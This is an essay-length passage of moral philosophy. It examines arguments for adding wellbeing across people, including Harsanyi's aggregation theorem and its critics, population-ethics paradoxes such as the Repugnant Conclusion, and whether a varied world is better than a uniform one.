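Utilitarians who add wellbeing across people can't defend the sum by inventing extra components, so they need an argument for adding. For a long time they offered very little. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person but never explained why. John Harsanyi tried to supply an argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

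### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about *prospects*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it assumes a fixed group of people. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but Greaves puts the premises in terms of what is better:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
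3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

The third premise is Pareto applied to prospects instead of outcomes. It follows from the three premises that this formula ranks prospects by how good they are overall:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Each u is one person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the number whose expected value ranks prospects for that person, and each a is a positive weight.

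The proof starts from the third premise, which says that two prospects are equally good if they give everyone the same expected utilities. Overall value therefore depends only on those utilities. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two prospects offer, and by the second premise the overall value is halfway too. With other probabilities, both are averages weighted by those probabilities. The only functions that preserve averages in this way are weighted sums, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

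We can check this with two people, Ann and Ben. Let (0, 0) have an overall value of 0, let (1, 0) have a value of a, and let (0, 1) have a value of b. Compare two gambles:

| Gamble | Even chance of | Ann expects | Ben expects | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (a + b)/2 |
| All or nothing | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | W(1, 1)/2 |

The gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben, so they must be equally good overall. W(1, 1) therefore equals a + b, with nothing added or subtracted for equality.

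This rules out the earlier formula that subtracts half the gap between the best-off and worst-off person from the total. It gives "one winner" an expected value of 0.5 and "all or nothing" an expected value of 1. An egalitarian may accept that ranking because "all or nothing" guarantees equality, and Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to reject the third premise. But the formula can also favour an option that gives everyone worse prospects. Suppose we add 0.1 to everyone's utility in both outcomes of "one winner", so that Ann and Ben each expect 0.6. The formula gives it only 0.7, and so still favours "all or nothing", where they each expect 0.5.

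### Where equal weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utilities have their own unit, so we could multiply all of Ann's by ten and divide her weight by ten without changing the weighted sum. Equal weights therefore have no meaning until we can compare Ann's gains with Ben's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi proved at most that overall good is a weighted sum.

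Suppose we can make the comparison, and 0 and 1 stand for the same levels of wellbeing for Ann as for Ben. Then Anonymity implies that (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1), so a equals b. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont proved versions of the theorem that derive equal weights from a premise like this.

In a separate argument, Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. A rational, self-interested observer will rank societies by their members' average utility, which gives the same ranking as total utility when the number of people is fixed. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi as claiming that this takes no "additional ethical postulates". That is hard to accept, because giving the observer the same chance of being each person is itself an ethical postulate, though a very attractive one.

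John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to reach a different result. He thought that people who didn't know their place in society would try to make the worst position as good as possible. In the earlier example, Harsanyi's observer picks (9, 1, 2) over (4, 4, 3) because its average is higher, at 4 against about 3.7. Rawls's choosers pick (4, 4, 3) because its worst-off person has 3 rather than 1. Greaves notes that Harsanyi assumes standard decision theory here and that Rawls's rule departs markedly from it.

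### Are the numbers wellbeing?

Utilitarians add up wellbeing, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that nothing in the theorem connects the two. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Broome calls this "the standard objection". Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Then wellbeing levels of (9, 4) rank above (16, 0), because total utility is higher (3 + 2 > 4 + 0), even though total wellbeing is lower (13 < 16). This is the ranking of a *prioritarian*, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

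Broome replies by doubting that we have any clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is for someone than another, apart from our judgements about risk. Greaves develops this into a defence of Harsanyi. Whether a cube "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves thinks that "wellbeing" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People agreed about which lives were better, and roughly about the size of some differences, but their use of the word didn't determine one exact scale. Harsanyi then chose a scale, as a physicist might choose between two precise meanings of "mass".

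Sen and Weymark would need some other scale for wellbeing, and Greaves finds few candidates. If happiness is all that matters, we might count the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or measure whatever happens in the brain when people are happy. But there might be many tiny steps between two high levels of happiness even if the difference between those levels hardly matters. Utilities at least come from judgements about which differences are worth a risk.

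This defence seems right, but it makes Harsanyi's result weaker. Prioritarians can accept all three premises if they agree that a prospect's value for a person is the expected square root of wellbeing. They would then rank everything as Harsanyi does and disagree only about which quantity to call wellbeing. Prioritarians who instead think that a prospect's value for a person is their expected wellbeing have to reject the third premise, even for a society of one. They must say that a guaranteed wellbeing of 4 is better overall than an even chance of 9 or 0, even though the gamble is better for the only person affected.

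However we interpret the numbers, the theorem still rules out many ways of combining them. With three or more people, no change of scale turns "the total minus half the gap" into a sum, because how much Ann's gains count against Ben's depends on whether a third person's wellbeing is between theirs or below both.

### Fair chances

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection targets the second premise. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate it with two patients who have equal claims to one kidney. Holding a lottery seems better than simply giving the kidney to one of them. Segal gives a numerical example in *Randomization and fairness*. Giving the good to one person yields utilities of (1, 0), giving it to the other yields (0, 1), and tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The sum is 1 in all three cases, so by this measure the coin toss is no better. The axioms require this result because they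 imply that any gamble between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either.

Broome answers with a theory that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to their strength. He says this theory "provides a good explanation of the fairness of lotteries". Sharadin explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that when the good can't be divided, a chance of getting it serves as a substitute for a share. On this theory, a patient who dies after a fair lottery had a chance that a patient who was passed over did not, so Diamond was wrong to give the two outcomes the same numbers. If being denied a chance makes a person worse off by 0.2, giving the kidney straight to Ann yields (1, −0.2), a total of 0.8, while flipping the coin still yields 1.

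This again uses the method of redescription. Unlike some other uses, it explains something, because people do complain of having had no chance. But it has the same technical problem as "happiness deserved". The axioms of expected utility cover every assignment of probabilities to outcomes, including one that makes it certain that Ben loses a fair lottery. That is impossible, because a lottery he is certain to lose isn't fair. Anyone who relies on Broome's answer must either rank such impossible prospects or find a proof that doesn't need them.

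### When people disagree about the facts

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's results don't extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where people have their own. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. Ann and Ben consider a bet on it that gives the winner 1 and takes 2 from the loser. Each expects to gain 0.7, so the third premise favours the bet, even though it lowers their total by 1 whatever the weather.

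Ann and Ben agree about the bet only because they disagree about the rain, and at least one of them has badly misjudged the chance of it, so addition isn't to blame for this. Mongin and d'Aspremont argued that society should defer to people about their tastes but not about matters of fact. A utilitarian can accept this and apply the third premise only with one shared set of probabilities, but Harsanyi's argument then no longer rests on respecting what people actually want.

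### When people can't rank their options

If some careers are neither better nor worse than others for a person, as Raz and Chang believe, that person's ranking is incomplete and violates Harsanyi's first premise. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) proves a version of the theorem for incomplete rankings. It represents each person's ranking, and society's, by a set of utility functions, similar to the range of weightings discussed earlier. Given Pareto and a technical condition, each of society's functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set.

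So society still adds utilities, but it may use only a few of the possible sums. Suppose Ann and Ben are both undecided between a hospital and a park. Each has one utility function that gives the hospital 3 and the park 2, and another that gives the hospital 2 and the park 3. Society could use only the sum of the two functions that favour the hospital, and so rank the hospital above the park even though neither Ann nor Ben does. This doesn't violate Pareto, which applies only when everyone ranks the two options.

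Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle called Pareto\*. Under Pareto\*, society shouldn't consider one prospect at least as good as another if no individual does. Neither Ann nor Ben considers the hospital at least as good as the park, or the park at least as good as the hospital, so society has to leave the two unranked. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, as long as there is some pair of outcomes that every function of every person ranks the same way, Pareto\* holds exactly when society uses at least one weighted sum for *every* combination of individual functions. When everyone has the same set of functions, Pareto and Pareto\* together require society to have that set too, apart from changes of unit and zero.

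Pareto\* is plausible if people are undecided because their values conflict. It is less plausible if they just haven't thought hard enough, since a planner who has studied hospitals and parks might be right to form a view before anyone else does.

### Populations of different sizes

Harsanyi held the number of people fixed. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson asked what happens when it varies. Suppose a ranking of populations is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies Pareto and Anonymity. Suppose too that it is separable in a strong sense, so that a comparison never depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect, or even on whether they ever exist. Finally, suppose that for at least one population there is a level of wellbeing at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse. They showed that overall value must then take this form,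 in which c is that *critical level* and g is some increasing function:

V = [g(w₁) − g(c)] + [g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)]

For populations of the same size, separability means we can add up a function g of each person's wellbeing w, and Anonymity makes g the same for everyone. Separability also means the critical level c doesn't depend on who else exists, so we can subtract the same g(c) for each person. If g is a straight line, each person contributes w − c. If c is also zero, where zero is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, the result is the total view.

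The argument for adding relies mostly on the strong form of separability, which there is good reason to accept. Derek Parfit thought that research into ancient Egypt couldn't be relevant to whether we should have children. On the average view it could be, because the average includes everyone who has ever lived. Some philosophers accept this kind of dependence for other reasons, including a concern for variety, which later sections discuss.

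The total view implies what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any population of wonderful lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. For example, 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. A population with a wellbeing of 0.1 each has a larger total once it contains more than 10 trillion people.

Many people take this to refute the total view, but rejecting addition isn't enough to avoid the conclusion. Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, restates an argument that goes through an intermediate population, A+. With some numbers supplied, it runs as follows:

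- A has 10 billion people at 100.
- A+ has the same people at 100 and another 10 billion at 50, whose lives are well worth living.
- B has 20 billion people at 80.

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since it only adds good lives. B seems better than A+, since it has a higher average and total, and everyone is equally well off. So B doesn't seem worse than A. If we repeat these steps about thirty times, doubling the population each time, we reach an enormous population at about 0.1 that is not worse than A. An average theorist can stop the argument by saying that A+ is worse than A. We have to stop it somewhere, but several philosophers have proved that every way of doing so violates some other plausible principle.

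In *Papers in Population Ethics*, Thornley (2023) identifies two claims that together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. The first is that adding a life improves a population if and only if that life is good for the person living it. The second is that if adding lives of a given quality improves a population, then enough lives of that quality are better than any other population.

On critical-level views, a life can be good for the person living it without improving the population. If the critical level c is 5, lives at 0.1 each contribute −4.9, and no number of them is better than A. But ten lives at 1 contribute −40, while one life of terrible suffering at −30 contributes −35. Creating the one terrible life is then better than creating the ten mildly good ones, an example of what Gustaf Arrhenius named the *Sadistic Conclusion*. The view also still implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion,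 because more than 9.5 trillion lives at 5.1 are better than A.

We can soften the Sadistic Conclusion by replacing the critical level with a range and counting one population as better only if it has more value at every level in the range. Creating the terrible life is then no longer better. But Thornley shows that this creates another problem. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5, and compare a world of 10 billion people at 100 with a world of 10 billion people at −100. If we add 700 billion people at 2, all glad to be alive, to the happy world, its value at a critical level of 5 falls to −1,150 billion. The miserable world's value at that level is −1,050 billion, so the happy world is no longer better.

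*Lexical* views deny that numbers can always make up for quality. They treat lives as having higher and lower goods and consider the lower ones only to break ties. Risk makes these views hard to accept, as it did with fingers and chocolate. In *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), Thomas argues against one of Parfit's views. On this view, the value added by each extra good life doesn't diminish, yet no number of lives barely worth living is better than A. Let Z be a large population of such lives and Z+ a population ten times as large. Compare Z+ for certain with a gamble that gives A one time in a hundred and Z otherwise. If Z+ for certain is better, then A is less than a hundred times as far above Z as Z+ is. But since the value of extra lives doesn't diminish, a population a trillion times larger than Z+ is vastly more than a hundred times as far above Z, so it must be better than A. To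 avoid this conclusion, we would have to prefer the gamble however small the chance of A, even if it were one in a trillion trillion.

### Tiny probabilities and tiny harms

Combined with expected value, the total view has its own problem with small chances. It implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating slightly more than a million trillion good lives is better than creating a million equally good lives for certain. The same is true of any probability above zero if the number of lives is large enough, a result philosophers call *fanaticism*.

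We might avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on value. For example, if t is the total, we could use t/(1 + t), which never reaches 1 and ranks populations with positive totals exactly as the total does. But in the case of Ann and Ben, it gives "one winner" an expected value of 0.5 and "all or nothing" only about 0.33, though the gambles are equally good for each of them. A ceiling on the total therefore violates Harsanyi's third premise. We could instead count each person for less when there are more people, as the average view does, but then we lose separability. Or we could keep the sum and ignore sufficiently small probabilities, which means giving up expected value. Fanaticism comes from combining addition without limit with weighting by probability, not from adding alone.

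Adding up many small harms raises a similar problem, even when no risk is involved. In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. He is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If his ordeal has a value of −1,000 and each viewer would lose 0.01 from the interruption, leaving him there gives the higher total when more than 100,000 people are watching. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many viewers there are.

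Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007) uses more extreme numbers. It asks whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky concluded that the specks would be worse. The usual argument for this is a sequence like the one about higher pleasures, in which each step makes the harm slightly milder and the number of victims much larger. Many people also distrust their intuitions about such huge numbers.

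Harsanyi's premises suggest a better argument. Imagine that 500 million viewers each have the same chance of being the one trapped in the transmitter room. Under a policy of finishing the match, each viewer has an expected loss of 0.000002 and a gain of 0.01, so the policy improves everyone's prospects. People accept similar trade-offs whenever they drive somewhere for a trivial reason. A defender of Scanlon can reply that Jones no longer faces a small chance, and that telling him the policy was once in his interest doesn't justify leaving him in agony. That fairly describes how things look to Jones, but it means we should break a policy that everyone had reason to want once we learn the victim's name, and it isn't obvious why learning a name should matter so much.

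### The separateness of persons

Rawls thought these problems all arose because utilitarianism extends to society the trade-offs that the dentist's patient makes within one life. He argued that utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good.

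Rawls's diagnosis fits Harsanyi's impartial observer, who imagines everyone's lives as possible futures for a single chooser, but not the theorem about Ann and Ben, in which each person keeps their own ranking and nobody imagines being anyone else. The earlier complaint that victims get no compensation applies to both arguments, but it also applies to rules that don't add wellbeing. For example, Rawls's own choosers would take a great deal from the best-off to help the worst-off, without compensating the best-off.

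Another version of the objection concerns how utilitarians value people. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antivenom to save one. She sees that total wellbeing will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep moral mistake by treating the two people as interchangeable means to a larger total.

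But Chappell denies that utilitarians have to think like Connie. They can hold that each person's wellbeing is separately worth wanting for its own sake. Chappell calls this view *token-pluralistic utilitarianism*, where a *token* is a particular instance, not a kind. Someone with this view would save either victim but would feel torn, because either choice frustrates one of their desires. When a large benefit to one person outweighs a smaller harm to another, the harm is still something to regret, unlike $5 invested to earn $10. This is close to Hurka's answer to the argument from regret. Chappell adds that we may well regard our own pleasures at different moments as interchangeable, which would explain why trade-offs within a life bother us less.

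The philosopher Seth Lazar has made two objections. In one, which Chappell quotes in *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), he argues that nobody could value total wellbeing for its own sake but individual wellbeing only as a means, because the total just *is* everyone's wellbeing taken together. But people do value some things this way. Chappell's example is a foot massage. If you don't care which foot is massaged, you want the pleasure, and each foot's share matters to you only as part of it. Connie has the same attitude to different people's wellbeing.

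*Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* (Chappell 2018) discusses Lazar's other objection, that the separateness of persons is about what we ought to do, not how we should feel about it. Connie and the token-pluralist perform exactly the same acts, and if it is wrong to sacrifice one person for others, feeling torn doesn't make it right. This is true, but then the objection is that utilitarians reach the wrong verdicts about sacrifice, and utilitarians will want an argument for that. The separateness of persons can't be the argument if it only means a right not to be sacrificed.

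Chappell later tried to turn the charge around, arguing in *Separate people have independent value* that people who refuse to add are the ones who fail to value individuals independently. We can see the point by imagining viewers joining the audience in Scanlon's example one at a time. If no number of them could outweigh Jones, the loss to the billionth viewer seems to make little or no difference to what we should do, even though it is as bad for that viewer as the first loss was for the first viewer.

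Scanlon could answer that we do consider each viewer's complaint, by comparing it with Jones's, and that Jones's is stronger every time. Valuing people separately doesn't settle the dispute, because someone could want each person's good for its own sake and still give priority to whoever has most at stake. We need a further premise about how separate concerns for each person combine into a sum. The strongest candidate so far is Harsanyi's requirement that a prospect that is better for everyone must be better overall.

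## Is a varied world better than a uniform one?

Harsanyi's requirement compares worlds by how well off each person is, regardless of how alike their lives are. Thomas Aquinas thought likeness matters. In the thirteenth century he wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. He reasoned that "two natures are better than one only", in the longer passage in First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference*. He thought the perfection of the universe depends on the diversity of kinds in it, not on the number of individuals of a single kind.

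This ranking of angels and stones violates separability, because replacing a stone with an angel is an improvement when there is nothing else, but not when there is already an angel. Value could still be a sum over kinds of things rather than over individuals. If the first angel is worth 10, a second angel adds only 0.5 and the first stone is worth 1, then two angels total 10.5, while an angel and a stone total 11. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, quotes Aquinas's remark and defends a similar idea about population, that adding people has more value when there are few.

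Aquinas's view belongs to a long tradition. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on population ethics from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill traces the *principle of plenitude* to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. According to this principle, a perfectly good and powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life, not just the best kind. Many of these philosophers needed to explain why a perfect creator would make lesser things such as stones, which weakens the tradition as evidence that variety is better. But people who don't need to explain this often also judge a varied world to be better.

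### Copied people and copied colonies

MacAskill compares two worlds. In *Variety*, a vast number of people all have very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike. They differ in body, personality, interests and achievements, but the best-off are only modestly better off than the worst-off. *Homogeneity* has just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in *Variety* and has the same experiences from birth to death.

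MacAskill thinks Variety is better. His general claim, which he calls the *Value of Variety*, is that other things equal, a world with many kinds of excellent life is better than one of the same size with a single kind repeated.

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, gives a different example. A society is sending ships to distant stars, where each will start a permanent colony of about a million people. The founders will travel as frozen embryos, and robots will raise them. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries copies of the same million embryos. This is easier, so the society can send more ships, say fifteen. Under the Unique Plan, it can send only ten, but each colony has different founders and develops its own way of life.

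Livermore removes the practical reasons for choosing the Unique Plan. Different colonies are less likely to all fail in the same way, but he assumes that the Identical Plan's extra ships more than make up for this. Colonists might value their own projects less if they knew that near-copies of themselves were doing the same things elsewhere, but he assumes that they don't care. He also measures wellbeing by pleasure or by what people actually want, so the copies can't make the colonists' lives worse if the colonists don't mind them. The Identical Plan then produces more wellbeing. Livermore still finds the Unique Plan more attractive because it contains a greater variety of experience.

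### Why Pareto and Anonymity favour Homogeneity

Nearly every well-known theory of population ethics prefers Homogeneity to Variety. MacAskill shows why by introducing a third world, which we can call Improved Variety. With only three people and some numbers for their wellbeing, the worlds are:

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Sculptor, 10 | Sailor, 9 | Mathematician, 8 |
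| Improved Variety | Sculptor, 10 | Sailor, 10 | Mathematician, 10 |
| Homogeneity | Sculptor, 10 | Sculptor, 10 | Sculptor, 10 |

The argument has three steps:

1. Improved Variety has the same people as Variety. The sailor and the mathematician are better off and the sculptor is no worse off, so by Pareto it is better.
2. Improved Variety and Homogeneity both have three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
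3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The argument doesn't assume that value is a sum, so it also applies to the average view, prioritarianism, and the egalitarian formula that subtracts half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off. That formula gives Homogeneity 30 and Variety 26. Rejecting addition is therefore not enough to make variety valuable, and we have to reject Pareto or Anonymity.

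Anonymity is the obvious one to reject, since it ignores everything about people except how well off they are. But Pareto also conflicts with giving variety much weight. Suppose the sailor and the mathematician could both have become sculptors, each with a wellbeing of 10. This would have been better for them and worse for nobody, but it would have made the world less varied. Livermore accepts that the more varied world must sometimes be better in such cases, because otherwise variety would only break ties. He keeps a weaker form of Pareto, which applies when two worlds are equally varied.

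### From one life to many

Suppose you could live for an extraordinarily long time, and could either repeat the best possible experience or have many different wonderful ones. MacAskill expects most people to choose the different experiences, even if they would never get bored of the repeated one. He thinks that if variety is good within a life, it is probably good across lives too.

The forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* uses examples of amnesia to separate the value of variety from the effect of boredom. Eating the same ice cream twice, having forgotten the first time, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once. It is less clear that watching a great film twice in this way would be twice as good. And it seems awful to write a song, forget it, and then write the same song again, even though the musician isn't bored. On this view, pleasures like ice cream can add up,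 while creative work has to be varied.

We could get from one life to many by judging a population as if we were going to live every life in it, one after another. A comment on *Population ethics and the value of variety* calls this principle "Live Every Life Once", and the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare used similar ideas. The principle favours Variety if you would rather live as the sculptor, then the sailor, then the mathematician than as the same sculptor three times.

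But this depends on the observer living all the lives. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of each life but lives only one, would choose Homogeneity, because it guarantees 10 while Variety offers an average of 9. Both observers are impartial, and it is hard to see why we should prefer the observer who lives every life unless we already think of everyone as parts of a single person.

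The principle also has some odd consequences. As the same comment points out, if people value keeping one religion throughout their lives, the principle implies that Alice and Bob should share a religion. And if a life that improves is better than one that declines, the value of a population depends on the order in which we join its lives together, even though those lives have no natural order.

The song example doesn't carry over easily either. The musician wanted to add something to their life's work and failed. If two musicians on distant planets write the same song, each has still written a song that is new to them, and the coincidence seems harmless.

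Another of MacAskill's analogies already involves different people. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps the first instance of an excellent kind of experience is special too. However, we admire first instances partly because they are original or especially difficult. If an exact copy of Michelangelo on another planet carved an exact copy of the *David* without knowing of ours, his achievement would seem just as great. If so, we value originality rather than being first, and people in Homogeneity could be as original as anyone.

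People may already be reacting to sameness when they think about the Repugnant Conclusion. Livermore notes that the philosopher David Heyd describes its enormous population as "swarming", a word that suggests a crowd of people who are all alike. Livermore then imagines that the people in this population, whose lives are barely worth living, are as different from each other as the people in a small, happy population. He finds it less obvious that preferring the larger population would then be repugnant. This suggests that variety influences our judgements about populations, but doesn't show that it should.

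### Is variety good where nobody benefits?

Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, try to test whether variety is valuable in itself. In their first thought experiment, the universe is about to be destroyed, and only the contents of one space capsule will survive. They think it would be better to put in a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. That preference might come from caring about relics of human civilisation, as people care about Napoleon's hat because it was his. So they replace the household objects with "blarghs", "criftulas" and "dombits", about which we know only that they differ from each other, and let a random process fill the capsule. They would still hope for one of each.

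Many people will have no preference about blarghs. Livermore's view gives them no reason to have one, because he thinks variety matters in itself only when it is variety of experience. If Baum and Owe are right about the capsule, variety has a value independent of wellbeing. If they are wrong, it could still be good for *lives* to be varied, but we couldn't derive this from a general principle that two kinds of thing are better than one.

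Their next example is a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible without changing anything else of value. Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to moderate diversity, as in a painting that is neither plain nor messy, but they lean towards thinking that more diversity is always better. Even so, given 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 kinds instead of 100, because having more of some kinds than others makes the overall pattern more varied.

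Finally, they imagine a genie who will arrange the whole cosmos in whatever way is morally best. The arrangement with the most wellbeing might consist of one small pattern of matter repeated everywhere. One of the two authors would accept this and use diversity only to break ties. The other would sacrifice some wellbeing for diversity, but not much. They conclude that diversity may be a weak value compared with others.

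A person can think variety is good in itself and still choose the uniform world. In MacAskill's example, if variety only breaks ties, it makes Improved Variety better than Homogeneity, but Homogeneity is still better than Variety because it contains more wellbeing. Someone who gives variety a small weight might also rank Homogeneity above Variety, depending on how much less wellbeing Variety contains.

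Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He thinks we would hope for life rather than bare rock, for something like reefs, bats and foxes rather than just microbes, and for creatures who make art and wonder about the stars. He thinks we would also hope that they disagree, even about ethics, where he says there is often no single best answer. He admits that he isn't giving an argument, only describing the planet vividly in the hope that we already agree.

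Most of us probably do agree, but much of what we hope for isn't variety itself. Foxes can enjoy their lives in a way that microbes presumably can't, and creatures who make art and argue about ethics probably have richer lives than creatures who don't. To isolate the value of variety, we would have to compare a varied planet with a uniform one whose inhabitants have equally rich and happy lives, and that judgement is much less clear.

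### Other explanations of the judgement

Variety is useful, and some people think it is valuable only for that reason. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that there should be different "experiments of living", because people are imperfect and need to find out which ways of life are good. He added that people differ too much for any single way of life to make them all happy. He took the book's epigraph from Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that people develop fully only if they have freedom and a variety of situations.

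Schwitzgebel describes a similar case for moral diversity made by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. When people care about different things, some try to cure cancer while others help the homeless, and a few develop unusual moral ideas that turn out to be right, as the first abolitionists did. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a reply to MacAskill, also argues that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about.

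These reasons don't apply to Homogeneity. Its inhabitants already have the best life available, and because they are copies, it suits them all equally well. But our dislike of Homogeneity may still come from habits we formed in a world where variety is useful and enjoyable. Monists say much the same about Ross's two universes.

We can partly test this by looking at bad lives. In a comment on MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), a reader replaces the wonderful experiences with tortures and finds that they just want less suffering. In his replies to comments on the paper, MacAskill says he is weakly inclined to think that a variety of tortures makes things worse, and Baum and Owe tentatively agree about agonising pain. But suppose everyone in one hell suffers the same torture, at −10, and each person in another suffers a different torture, at between −8 and −10. If variety matters as much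 among bad lives as among good ones, the uniform hell could be better, which is very hard to believe because nobody in it suffers less and most people suffer more.

MacAskill points out that we could value variety only among good experiences. We would then have to explain why variety stops mattering when experiences are bad. This is easy to explain if our preference for variety comes from habit, because we learned to like variety by enjoying different things.

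Another explanation is that we aren't sure what is valuable, so a varied world is a hedge. MacAskill accepts that we should sometimes hedge but still finds Homogeneity worse after taking this into account. Hedging also favours a mixture only if we are averse to risk about value itself, which Bernoulli's Hypothesis rules out. Suppose there are two kinds of life, each with an even chance of being the only valuable kind. A hundred lives of one kind give an even chance of 100 valuable lives or none, while fifty of each guarantee 50. The expected number of valuable lives is 50 either way.

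Perhaps people's wellbeing instead depends on the differences between them. One commenter on MacAskill's replies suggests that relationships are part of a good life and that a relationship with your own clone would be less valuable. The happiest person in Variety might then be much less happy in Homogeneity. This seems to explain much of what is unattractive about Homogeneity, but it doesn't apply to Livermore's colonies, each of which contains a million different people. The commenter thinks many copies of an improved Earth would be far less troubling than many copies of one person. If most people agree, much of our reaction to Homogeneity is concern for the people in it.

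MacAskill could insist that their wellbeing is at 10 whatever we imagine their relationships to be like. But, as Paolo Lammens argues in another comment on MacAskill's post, it is almost impossible to keep this stipulation in mind. Nobody has had an experience that stays perfect however often it recurs. When we imagine one, we may assume that it would get worse, and so subtract for boredom even though the wellbeing numbers already account for it.

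### Can a world improve if nobody gains?

MacAskill summarises Elliott Thornley's objection to the Value of Variety as follows: to move from Homogeneity to Variety, we have to make some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. It is hard to know what we could say to that person, since nobody benefits from the world being more varied. This objection doesn't depend on explaining away the intuition in favour of variety.

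In a simpler example, nothing is lost. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never know of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one of them gets an equally enjoyable foot massage instead. Neither person has any reason to prefer either world. Some critics suspect that we prefer the second only because we imagine someone who can see into both rooms and would find the variety more interesting, though no such person exists.

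Livermore would compare variety with equality, which is also a feature of the whole distribution that no individual has to notice. But if we prefer wellbeings of (6, 6) to (2, 10), we can point to the person who gains four units, which we can't do with the foot massage.

MacAskill replies that the objection rules out too much. If a world can never be better without being better for someone, then art, knowledge and wild nature have no value beyond what they do for people or other creatures. He also compares the worse-off person in Variety with a single moment in a varied life. That moment could have been the best possible one, but this is no grounds for complaint, because the moment is part of a richer life.

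The comparison with moments has the same problem as the dentist example. The person who lives through a less pleasant moment also enjoys the others, but the sailor never experiences being a sculptor or a mathematician. MacAskill's point about art and nature is better, although it will persuade only people who already believe in such values.

Neil Levy's *assimilation machine*, which Baum and Owe discuss, may persuade a few more people. The machine painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority culture into members of the majority culture. They may be better off afterwards, but most of us would still think something bad had happened when their culture disappeared. Levy doubts that diversity is the main reason for this reaction, because losing one of many cultures barely reduces the total variety. We may care about that particular culture instead. The example is therefore better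 evidence against Pareto than for the Value of Variety.

Thornley's objection is also less serious if different people would exist in the two worlds. If the alternative to Variety is a world of sculptors in which the sailor would never have been born, the sailor can hardly complain about having a wellbeing of 9. But if the same people would exist in both worlds, variety makes someone worse off.

The difference between creating people and helping them matters even more in a rescue. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* imagines that we can save either eleven identical people or ten different ones. The eleven would argue that we should save them because there are more of them, and they probably don't care much about having copies. Another commenter thinks that identical people might value themselves less and might want us to save someone different. Some might, but if they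 want to live as much as anyone else, we should save the eleven, because each of them would lose as much by dying as any of the ten would.

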